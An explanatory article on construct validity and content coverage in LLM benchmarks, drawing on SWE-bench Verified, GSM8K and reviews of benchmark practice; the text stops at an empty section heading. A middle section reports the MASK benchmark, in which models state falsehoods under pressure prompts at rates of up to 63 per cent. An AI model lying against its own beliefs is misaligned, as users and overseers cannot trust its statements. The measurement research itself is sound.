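# Construct definition and content coverage in LLM benchmarks

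## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A benchmark for large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run their models on the set and publish the results, and researchers, buyers and regulators use them to compare models. The published score measures performance only on that set, but most readers take it to measure something broader, such as reasoning, safety or competence in a profession.

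Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 arithmetic word problems correctly, and a headline claims that the model can reason. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, distinguishes two steps between the score and the claim. The first goes from these 500 questions to others of the same kind, and ordinary statistics can handle it. If the 500 are a random sample of their kind, the score of 86 per cent has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and a sample of 50,000 would reduce that margin to about 0.3 points. The second step goes from questions of this kind to reasoning, which also includes differently worded problems, other formats and the conditions under which people will use the model. Adding more arithmetic word problems would give a more precise estimate of how well the model solves such problems, but it would not support the second step.

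Measurement specialists call the soundness of this larger step validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 LLM benchmarks, defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark targets. A score's validity therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. If all 500 questions were school arithmetic, 430 correct answers would be good evidence that the model does school arithmetic well, but little evidence that it can reason.

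### Items, constructs and loadings

Each question or task in a benchmark is an *item*. Under the simplest scoring rule, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. The *total score* is the sum or the average of the item scores, so a model that answers 430 of 500 items correctly has a total score of 430 or 0.86.

A *construct* is an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which anyone can measure with a tape. Mathematical reasoning, coding ability and safety are constructs. Most constructs have distinct parts, called *aspects*. For example, geometry is an aspect of school mathematics.

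An *operational definition* states a construct precisely enough to decide which behaviour counts as evidence of it and which tasks fall within it. "Thinking well about numbers" is too vague, because two people could disagree about whether it includes a logic puzzle. In psychology, "operational definition" also has an older, stricter sense, in which the measuring procedure is the definition, so hunger means hours since the last meal. Few people who talk about reasoning in LLMs would define it this way.

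*Content coverage* is how fully, and in what proportions, the items represent the aspects of the construct. In *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025) give the standard example of a mathematical aptitude test, which has to cover algebra, geometry and arithmetic without overemphasizing any one of them. Evidence about coverage is called content validity evidence, and it comes mostly from experts who compare the items with the construct's definition.

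A *loading* is a number for how strongly the responses to an item depend on a given underlying attribute. Stanford AIMS Lab writes the response of model $i$ to item $j$ as

$$Y_{ij} = \lambda_j\,\theta_i + \gamma_j\,N_i + z_{ij}$$

$\theta_i$ is the model's standing on the construct, and $\lambda_j$ is the item's loading on it. $N_i$ is some other property of the model that affects its answers, such as a habit of picking option A, and $\gamma_j$ is the item's loading on that property. The last term, $z_{ij}$, covers whatever is peculiar to this item. Answers scored only as right or wrong need a nonlinear version of the formula, but the same reasoning applies. An item can load on several things at once, so a geometry problem written in long, dense prose loads on both geometry and reading.

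Averaging the formula over all the items of a benchmark gives

$$\bar{Y}_i = \bar{\lambda}\,\theta_i + \bar{\gamma}\,N_i + \bar{z}_i$$

As the number of items grows, $\bar{z}_i$ shrinks towards zero, provided the peculiarities of different items are unrelated. The middle term does not change. If every item favours models that tend to choose option A, ten thousand such items will produce a stable score, but the error from this bias will remain.

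### Two ways for the claim to fail

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) names two major threats to interpreting a score as a measure of a construct. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when an assessment is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when an assessment is too broad and scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, which the formula above represents with $N_i$. Messick thought that both were present in all assessments, so the practical question is how much of each a given benchmark has.

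SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problem reports from twelve open-source Python projects. A model is given the code and a report and must write a fix, which counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that 87 per cent of the items are bug fixes, 9 per cent are requests for new features and 4 per cent are reorganisations of existing code. Nearly half come from the web framework Django. The engineers who vetted the items estimated that about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. The benchmark includes hardly any system design or vague requirements, which take up much of a working engineer's week.

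Whether this is a fault depends on the claim. Brand and Denain think that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium problems in Python code on their own. The same items underrepresent the construct if the claim is that a model can do software engineering. Even within bug fixing, passing the tests is only part of the job. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed fixes that the automated grader had scored as correct, and judged that many of them would not be merged. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The three projects account for only 95 of the 500 items.

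The same 500 items also showed construct-irrelevant variance. The projects are public, so their code and its later repairs end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some items. Messick called this kind of problem irrelevant easiness, and one of his examples is a reading passage that some test takers already know well.

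OpenAI also audited 138 items that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the faulty tests added irrelevant difficulty by requiring details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working solutions. If every model fails such an item, all scores fall equally and the ranking does not change. But a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the missing name, and OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. The fault then creates score differences that reflect exposure to the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

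Hardly anyone would count memorised answers as coding ability, but Messick warned that other cases are contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct in the curriculum standards of American mathematics teachers. Whether an influence on scores is a fault therefore depends on how the construct is defined.

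### From psychological testing to AI

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association (APA) worked out what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests could be checked against an outside measure. For example, an employer who doesn't care how well applicants handle wooden blocks can still check whether a block test predicts something that does matter. For attributes such as proneness to anxiety, no single measure was good enough to serve as the standard, so the committee introduced the term construct validity for these cases. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that support for a construct has to come from a pattern of findings. In their illustration, an anxiety test correlates with sweating after bad exam news, acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and another anxiety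 scale, but not with social class or career aims.

Messick's 1995 paper combined the separate kinds of validity, including content coverage and prediction of outcomes, into one overall judgement about what a score means. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's rulebook, takes the same view. Its opening chapter, *Validity*, rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect, because each interpretation of the scores needs support for each use. A joint committee has since been revising that edition.

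AI researchers borrowed the idea of construct validity as their benchmarks moved from narrow tasks to abstract abilities. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) cites Bowman and Dahl's 2021 list of criteria for language benchmarks, some of which concern construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applies Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning to these benchmarks. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together, and should track scores on unrelated benchmarks less closely. A review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), includes failures of construct validity among nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking.

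### How tests and benchmarks come about

Benchmark developers borrowed the concept of a construct from psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological attributes, but not the methods that go with it. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2024) compares how the two fields develop tests, using grade-school mathematics as the example. Developers of a school test first define the construct, deciding which curriculum and grades it covers and whether pupils must apply their knowledge and reason with it or only show that they have it. They then plan the number, format and difficulty of the items. Subject experts write a pool of items, reviewers remove errors and biases, and a sample of pupils tries the items out. The developers use the trial answers to estimate how hard each item is and how well it separates stronger pupils from weaker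 ones, then revise and retest until the items work well. After the real test, they analyse the items again, exclude any that performed badly from the scoring, and publish a technical manual.

GSM8K is a benchmark of 8,500 grade-school word problems. Its creators wanted thousands of items and paid crowd workers to write them. They checked whether annotators agreed and how many items contained errors, and the final error rate was below 2 per cent. Fang and colleagues credit this work but object that GSM8K is not linked to any curriculum, that its grade levels are unclear, and that it covers only algebra, without geometry or data. Other benchmarks use existing material. MMLU, one of the most used, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which its creators picked from freely accessible online sources such as practice material for professional exams.

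Benchmarks tend to have more items than tests for people, partly because models don't tire, so developers can easily add items. The two kinds of developer also start from different theories. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe test developers as taking a causal view, in which the construct produces the answers and the developer tries to rule out other causes. Benchmark developers lean towards a representational view, in which a large enough collection of items stands for everything the ability involves. Having more items also makes scores more stable. A benchmark can score a single model, whereas the item statistics that test developers use require answers from many test takers.

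The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Some LLM researchers already analyse items statistically, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, and tests for people are not always short. *A Novel Psychometrics-Based Approach to Developing Professional Competency Benchmark* (Kardanova, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) states that such tests rarely exceed a dozen items, but the Big Five Questionnaire, a personality test that Milano and colleagues used, has 132.

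### Three claims about definition, proportion and size

Kardanova and colleagues at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow used psychometric principles to build a benchmark for teaching. Explaining why in October 2024, they made three claims without deriving them or giving data. They did not reject benchmarks altogether, and granted that a broad sample of behaviour may generalise better than a few standardised items. They also said that methods made for people need significant changes before anyone applies them to systems that predict the next piece of text.

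One claim is that nobody can demonstrate that a benchmark adequately represents a construct without a clear operational definition of that construct. This is a logical claim, so testing it means working out what a demonstration of coverage must include and whether any part of it is possible without a definition.

A total score can be read as reflecting each aspect of a construct in proportion to the number of items that measure it. If 400 of 500 mathematics items are algebra, algebra supplies 80 per cent of the items behind the total. Working through the scoring formula and examining data from real benchmarks can settle whether algebra also supplies 80 per cent of the differences between models.

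The remaining claim is that having fewer items allows a much deeper analysis of what they measure. This seems plausible because experts can study fifty items far more closely than fifteen thousand. It can also be tested against more evidence than the other claims, because researchers have already shortened large benchmarks and run item statistics on the full versions.

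## Why coverage cannot be shown without a definition

Kardanova and colleagues' claim about definitions follows from what coverage means, though they did not spell out the argument. Coverage describes how well a set of items represents a domain, which is the full range of tasks that the construct includes. To judge it, a reviewer has to know which tasks belong to the domain, how they divide into aspects and how much each aspect counts. The operational definition supplies this information. Without it, the reviewer can still count the items, sort them and look for errors, but has no defined domain to compare them with, and so cannot support a claim that the items do or do not cover the construct.

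Similarly, nobody can tell whether a list of a thousand names is a representative sample until someone specifies the population it should represent, such as voters in Norway or dentists in Oslo.

A benchmark that does not define what it measures may still cover its subject well, if its developers understood the subject well or were lucky. A reviewer could write a definition years later, compare the items with it, and find little missing. That comparison would provide evidence of coverage that was lacking before, even though the items had not changed.

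Readers can find a gap in a benchmark's coverage without a full definition of the construct. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a "reasoning" benchmark that contains only arithmetic word problems, and objects that it leaves out logical, causal, analogical and spatial reasoning. Anyone who agrees that reasoning includes even one of these can see the gap, even if they disagree about what else it includes. Showing that nothing important is missing is harder, because it requires a complete list of the construct's aspects.

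### One set of problems under three definitions

GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, shows why the definition matters. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model must work out how many each person gets. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) describes the contents fairly precisely. Solutions take two to eight steps and rely mainly on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. No problem needs a concept beyond early algebra, and most can be solved without defining a variable. The creators avoided problems built from a common template and aimed for a difficulty that would be challenging but not impossible for the large models of 2021.

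If the construct is skill at arithmetic word problems, the GSM8K creators' description comes close to an operational definition, since it names the operations, the number of steps and the most advanced concepts. The items also cover that domain well. Bean and colleagues, who used GSM8K as a worked example in their review, judged it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions. A stricter definition would also specify how large the numbers may be. Bean and colleagues make this point about AIME, a competition exam that bans calculators. Its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would not predict how well the model performs with larger numbers.

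The construct could also be school mathematics at a stated grade, which is roughly how Fang and colleagues read GSM8K when they objected that it covers algebra but not geometry or data. Lucy, August and colleagues (2024), in *MathFish*, estimated the gap using 385 standards from the Common Core, a US school curriculum. Each standard describes one skill or concept that pupils should learn. They had GPT-4 label every problem in GSM8K's test set with the standards it matched. By this estimate, the problems cover 32.2 per cent of the standards from kindergarten to the end of high school, and 56.1 per cent of those up to fifth grade. The problems and the labelling method were the same for both figures, so the difference comes from the choice of domain.

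Both percentages are rough. On problems whose correct labels were known, GPT-4 found exactly the right set of standards only 4.8 per cent of the time, and at least one right standard about half the time. It also assigned about three standards per problem, where the correct labels averaged fewer than two, so the true coverage is probably lower than the estimates. It was much better at placing problems in the right broad area. The areas it found most often in GSM8K were Operations and Algebraic Thinking, Expressions and Equations, and Ratios and Proportional Relationships. The Common Core puts word problems that use the four operations under the first of these, which helps to explain why Fang and colleagues say "algebra" where the creators say "basic arithmetic".

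A benchmark can also leave out much of school mathematics and be open about it. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) introduces MathCAMPS, a set of automatically generated problems based on 44 Common Core standards from kindergarten to eighth grade. Its developers chose standards for convenience, picking ones that suited automatic generation, but they list all 44 and say that they left out standards about conceptual understanding and visual reasoning. Readers can check that list against their own definition of school mathematics.

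*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of LLMs, classifies GSM8K under mathematical reasoning, the broadest reading of what it tests. Cobbe and colleagues more modestly called the problems useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". GSM8K covers mathematical reasoning reasonably well if the term means carrying out several calculations that depend on one another, but misses most of it if the term includes proving a statement, finding the flaw in an argument or picturing a shape from another side. No one can judge its coverage without first choosing between these meanings. Bean and colleagues noted that GSM8K's creators attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and recommended finding out how much each contributes.

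Fang and colleagues call GSM8K's construct under-specified, while Bean and colleagues think its creators made the scope clear. They differ mainly because they have different constructs in mind. Fang and colleagues take GSM8K to be a test of a school subject, so its items should follow that subject's curriculum. Bean and colleagues take it to be a test of reasoning on arithmetic problems, and the creators' description is nearly enough for that.

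### What a standard error assumes

The same gap appears in the statistics that accompany benchmark scores. A standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new sample of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual method for LLMs. It starts from the supposition that the questions came at random from a "super-population" of possible questions, which is hypothetical, infinite and unseen. If each answer is right or wrong, $\bar{s}$ is the share of right answers and $n$ is the number of questions, the standard error is

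$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

For the earlier example of 430 correct answers out of 500, the standard error is 1.55 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of about three points for a 95 per cent confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples. The true value here is the model's average over the whole super-population, so the interval has a clear meaning only if somebody can say which questions that population contains. The method cannot identify those questions if the benchmark's developers never described the population. This is not a mistake in the method, because Miller deliberately sets aside the merits of particular benchmarks.

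Take an imaginary model that solves 90 per cent of arithmetic problems and 50 per cent of geometry problems. On a benchmark of 1,000 arithmetic problems it scores about 90 per cent, with a margin of 1.9 points. If the construct is arithmetic, that is an accurate result. If it is school mathematics and half of that is geometry, the true value is 70 per cent, and the interval misses it by a wide margin. More generally, the value that the benchmark should estimate is

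$$\mu_D = \sum_a w_a\,p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the model's success rate on aspect $a$ and $w_a$ is the share of that aspect in the domain $D$. Testing the model gives the success rates, at least for aspects that have items. The shares have to come from the definition.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how much the accuracy of the usual 95 per cent interval depends on the population. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and drew many smaller sets from the results. The intervals contained the true score 99 per cent of the time when every set had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, but only 58 per cent of the time when the mix changed from one set to the next. An evaluator therefore has to know whether the construct's definition fixes the mix of subjects and levels.

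Qiu also used GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K questions into templates and generates many variants of each. Scores on sets of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual interval stayed about equally wide, so the share of intervals containing the true score fell from 99 to 51 per cent. That interval would be adequate if the construct were skill at those ten templates, but it is misleading here because the evaluator also wants to know about other templates.

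Miller had already recommended a correction for related questions, such as several questions about one passage. On the reading benchmark DROP, it tripled the standard error. But a correction calculated from the evaluated items requires items from several sources. Qiu tested this on SWE-bench Verified with sets of 40 tasks from a single software project. Resampling whole projects, a standard way to estimate this uncertainty, gave intervals that almost never contained the score on all 500 tasks, because there was only one project to resample. Qiu fixed the problem by using earlier results from ten other systems on all 500 tasks to estimate how much scores vary between projects, and therefore how much wider the intervals should be. The 40 tasks contained no information about the missing projects, just as a set of arithmetic problems contains no information about how much geometry belongs in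 school mathematics.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the standard method for calculating error bars usually makes them far too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend alternatives, including Bayesian ones. These improve the calculation, but the resulting intervals still need a population to refer to.

An evaluator can also make a narrower claim, about only the questions in the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, separates *benchmark accuracy*, meaning performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, meaning performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized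 accuracy. Benchmark accuracy needs no construct definition because the fixed questions are the whole domain, whereas generalized accuracy requires someone to define which questions count as similar.

### If one attribute causes all the answers

Some measurement theorists do not think that items have to represent a domain at all. A doctor can take a patient's temperature with one decent thermometer, without a representative sample of heat's effects. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom defines validity causally. In Stanford AIMS Lab's summary, a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it produce differences in the responses. On this definition, if a single reasoning ability produced the answers to both algebra and geometry problems, fifty good algebra problems would measure it without any geometry problems.

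LLM scores give this view some support, because models that do well on one kind of test mostly do well on the others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which scores on different tests had an average correlation of 0.73. One common factor, a statistical variable representing a shared influence on the scores, accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance.

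Whether the causal view fits depends on the construct. On that view the attribute $\theta$ comes first and each response $x_j$ is its effect, while a composite construct $C$ consists of its parts:

$$x_j = \lambda_j\,\theta + e_j \qquad\qquad C = \sum_a w_a\,x_a$$

The formula on the left is the earlier one for responses, with the error $e_j$ containing everything except the attribute. In the formula on the right, $x_a$ is performance on aspect $a$ and $w_a$ is its weight. Coverage matters for composites because removing an aspect changes the construct. Teaching competence without classroom management is a different construct, since classroom management is part of what the term means, whereas a patient's temperature stays the same if one thermometer is taken away.

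Many LLM benchmarks aim to measure composites. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed treated the target as made up of parts, and 36.5 per cent treated it as a single whole. One of their examples of a single ability was finding a way across a two-dimensional map. Their example of a composite was "agentic capabilities", which include recognising what a user wants and producing structured output. Professional competence and safety also look like composites, since no single attribute obviously leads a teacher both to write good lesson plans and to keep a classroom calm, or a model both to refuse to help with weapons and to protect private data.

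*Calling models with causal indicators "measurement models"* (2015), a commentary by psychometricians, warns that using the wrong model, by treating the parts of a construct as its effects, leads to poor fit and incorrect estimates. *Constructed measures and causal inference* argues that real data will often fit neither model, because usually several things act as causes, not one. Markus and Borsboom's *Reflective measurement models, behavior domains, and common causes* (2013) examines whether one variable can be both a common cause of the responses and a score over a domain of behaviour.

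Even where the causal view fits, developers still need a definition. If they believe that one attribute causes a model's answers, they have to rule out other causes, such as memory of the original fixes on SWE-bench Verified, and they cannot tell which causes are separate from the attribute without defining it.

The responses alone cannot show what caused them. Two separate but related abilities can produce exactly the same correlations as one general ability plus some specific skills. The common factor in LLM scores may also reflect something other than reasoning. In Ilić and Gignac's data, model size explained a quarter of the variance in this factor, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* treats the dominant factor in such analyses as largely a proxy for size.

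Kardanova and colleagues hold the causal view but still want items for every structural component of the construct. This makes sense for a competence such as teaching, where each component may be an attribute with its own effects. A developer can then measure each component with a few interchangeable items, but still needs the definition to know which components to measure.

### Definitions that come out of measurement

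In the natural sciences, precise definitions have often come after measurement, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes for temperature. Early instrument makers had little to go by except sensations of hot and cold. They built instruments that broadly agreed with those sensations, came to trust the instruments more than the sensations, and used them in work that eventually led to a thermodynamic definition.

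Psychological testing also allows researchers to revise a construct. *Primacy of theory?*, a discussion of theories of validity, notes that under Cronbach and Meehl's approach a measurement can either support a construct's validity or lead researchers to change the theory around it. Fang and colleagues describe how test developers also refine the construct while writing items. Benchmark results can prompt the same kind of revision. When NIST analysed the answers of 22 LLMs to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A developer who had defined advanced scientific ability by those ratings would have good reason to reconsider the definition.

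This is a good case against demanding a finished definition before anyone writes an item, but Kardanova and colleagues claim only that a developer cannot demonstrate coverage without a definition. At each round of revision, any demonstration depends on the current definition. The early instrument makers could also check their instruments against the agreed fact that boiling water is hotter than ice. For constructs without an agreed definition, Bean and colleagues suggest starting by saying what the construct is not, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. This lets a developer exclude some items but does not show that the rest cover the whole construct. When the definition changes, the developer has to check the old items again, because they may not cover the new version.

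Revising the definition can also go wrong. Developers who notice that their benchmark has only word problems could redefine reasoning as whatever those problems require. The benchmark would then cover reasoning completely, but "this model can reason" would mean only "this model solves these problems".

### Ranking and prediction without a construct

Many people use benchmarks to pick a model and may not care what the score measures. Miller observes that a score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in comparison with other models' scores. A team can also check whether a change broke something by running the same items before and after it. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly allows that a benchmark that responds to a meaningful change can be useful even if it is a poor label for a broad capability.

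Prediction can also work without named constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes work by Ruan and colleagues, who compressed seven benchmark scores for each of 77 models into three numbers per model. The procedure was purely statistical and did not require them to define reasoning or knowledge first. The three numbers kept 96.7 per cent of the variation in the scores and predicted performance on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks better than model size or training compute did.

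None of these uses requires a claim about coverage, so the argument about definitions does not apply to them, but it does apply when somebody gives the ranking a broader name. Suppose the imaginary model from earlier, which solves 90 per cent of arithmetic problems and 50 per cent of geometry problems, has a rival that solves 80 per cent of both. The first model is better at arithmetic, but which is better at mathematics depends on the share $w$ of the domain that is geometry. The first model scores $90 - 40w$ against the rival's 80, so it loses if geometry makes up more than a quarter. If one model beats another on every aspect, the order holds whatever the shares are, and the ranking needs only a list of aspects.

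Successful prediction is also weak evidence of what a score measures. *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct*, which is about tests of cognitive flexibility, accepts that a composite score may be enough to predict academic success. But choosing the items that best predict success does not show that the test measures flexibility. The same caution applies to the three numbers from Ruan and colleagues, the first of which accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation and largely tracks model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* proposes a model that separates size from capabilities and allows for measurement error, and this model predicted results on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately. Understanding what produces the scores can therefore help even someone who only wants predictions.

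Judging a benchmark by what it predicts requires a separate outcome to predict, such as how much time a coding assistant saves its users. If a developer can measure that outcome, a benchmark that predicts it is useful whatever its items contain, as long as the users and their work stay much the same. Reasoning in general has no outside measure that everyone trusts, and Stanford AIMS Lab points out that anyone who had a perfect one would not need the benchmark.

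## How often benchmarks define what they measure

Most benchmarks are named with ordinary words that have several meanings, and a developer has to choose one meaning before anyone can check the items against it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe this process with a framework adapted from political science. They start with the *background concept*, the full range of meanings people give a word. The *systematised concept*, which serves as an operational definition, is one explicit definition drawn from that range, together with the behaviour that counts as evidence and a rule for combining the evidence. The *measurement instrument* applies this definition through items, instructions to annotators and scoring rules, and the *measurements* are the resulting scores.

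Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument that measures it. One of their examples is regurgitation, in which a model repeats pieces of its training data. Anyone who measures it has to decide whether a repeated passage must be 30 or 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and whether a translation counts. Without a written definition, these decisions are recorded only in the instrument, where people arguing about copyright and privacy will struggle to find them.

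### Honesty, from word to score

Honesty is a useful example for the four steps because its background concept is so broad. An honest person tells the truth, admits ignorance and doesn't mislead by leaving things out. AI developers have sometimes used the word to mean only correctness. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) cites a 2023 Anthropic document that described honesty evaluations as tests of whether a model gives accurate and factual information.

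Ren and colleagues chose a narrower systematised concept, in which a model lies if it makes a statement $S$ that differs from its belief $B$, with the intent of causing a receiver to believe $S$. A model that is merely mistaken or stays silent is therefore not lying. Since people disagree about whether language models believe anything, the definition also has to say what counts as a belief. Ren and colleagues define it as the answer a model gives consistently when it is not under pressure to deceive.

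The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press statement. The evaluator also asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the question has a yes-or-no answer. A second language model identifies what each answer asserts, and a program compares the assertions. If the neutral answers conflict, the program records that the model has no belief. It also records evasive answers separately from lies.

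The definition includes the model's intent, but the benchmark does not check intent in individual answers. Ren and colleagues instead wrote scenarios in which a false answer could plausibly deceive somebody, so how well the benchmark covers intent depends on how well they wrote the scenarios.

The main measurement is the share of examples on which a model lies. Among the models tested, all from early 2025 or before, this share ranged from 13.1 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2.

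### A result that depends on the definition

Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between 27 models' results and the amount of computation used to train them. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one reverses the other. It was 0.873 for accuracy, measured on the neutral answers, and −0.599 for honesty, measured as the share of examples without a lie. Somebody who took honesty to mean correctness would conclude that models trained with more computation are more honest, even though those models tended to lie more often.

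The second conclusion is shakier than the first. Under the definition, a model without a consistent belief cannot lie, so ignorance raises its honesty score. The full results allow a comparison of several readings of the word (all figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the two kinds of explicit answer, honest and lying):

| Model | Accurate | Does not lie | Explicitly honest | Honest when it either lies or is explicitly honest |
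|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 73.4 | 47.6 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 55.5 | 21.8 | 33 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 37.0 | 14.2 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 86.9 | 13.9 | 51 |

Llama 3.2 1B ranks first if honesty means not lying and last if it means stating one's belief under pressure. On 73 per cent of the examples it neither lied nor stated its belief, because it evaded, refused or had no belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues removed the cases without a belief, the negative correlation between honesty and computation weakened. It disappeared under a stricter measure that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. It is safe to conclude that more computation did not make these models more honest, but whether it made them less honest depends on how honesty is defined.

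The paper's numbers are mostly consistent. According to the text, none of 30 models was explicitly honest more than 46 per cent of the time, but the full results list 32 models and give Claude 3.7 Sonnet 47.6 per cent. The team also labelled 150 examples by hand, and these labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time. Because roughly one label in seven differed, a gap of two or three points between models means little, but the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2 is far larger.

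### A count of 445 benchmarks

The main evidence on how often developers define what their benchmarks measure is the review by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. To check GPT-4o mini's screening, the team sorted 50 papers by hand. The model had kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review, along with two that didn't.

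The reviewers found a definition of the target in 78.2 per cent of the papers. They judged 52.2 per cent of these definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8 per cent to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. The share of all benchmarks with a widely agreed definition is therefore

$$0.782 \times 0.522 = 0.408$$

or about 41 per cent. Another 37 per cent had a contested definition and 22 per cent had none. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, summarise the review in the same way, saying that more than half of the benchmarks rest on a contested definition or no definition.

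The 41 per cent figure is uncertain. In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues describe the 47.8 per cent as a share of all benchmarks, not only of those with definitions. If that wording is right, and all the contested benchmarks gave a definition, the agreed share drops to about 30 per cent. The raw counts in the appendix put the agreed share at about 45 per cent, with 203 targets that have a widely agreed definition, 225 contested ones and 27 with no definition.

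A benchmark's definition can be good even if people dispute it. MASK's definition of lying excludes deliberate omissions, which many people would call dishonest, but it is clear about what counts. Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". A reader who knows which meaning the developers chose can use the score, even if another researcher would have chosen a different one.

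The 78.2 per cent figure probably overstates how many benchmarks have an operational definition. The reviewers judged whether a paper explicitly defined its target. A sentence describing reasoning as "the ability to draw conclusions" might count as a definition, though it would not help anyone decide whether a logic puzzle belongs in the benchmark.

### How far the reviewers agreed

Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Bean and colleagues report their agreement as a kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

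$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

$P_o$ is the share of cases in which the reviewers agreed and $k$ is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 0 means that they agreed no more often than people guessing at random, and 1 means that they always agreed. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. The questions about definitions did much worse than that:

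| Question | Result of the review | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define its target? | 78.2% yes | 53.7% | 0.073 |
| Is the definition contested? | 47.8% of definitions | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| Is the target made up of parts? | 61.2% yes | 58.5% | 0.378 |
| Do the authors offer evidence of validity? | 53.4% yes | 53.7% | 0.305 |
| How did the developers choose the items? | Several methods | 37.8% | 0.122 |
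| Do the claims fit the scope of the definition? | 435 yes, 18 no | 92.7% | 0.854 |

The reviewers agreed barely more than half the time even on whether a paper defines its target at all. Two people who each said yes to a random 78 per cent of papers would agree more often, about 66 per cent of the time. The sample is too small to make much of that difference, but the 78.2 per cent is still a rough figure, and another team could easily have arrived at a different one.

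The reviewers were experts, matched to papers in their own areas and working from a written codebook, yet they often disagreed about whether a paper contained a definition. Many of the definitions must therefore be hard to recognise, and an ordinary reader of benchmark scores is unlikely to do better than the reviewers.

### Choosing items and defending the result

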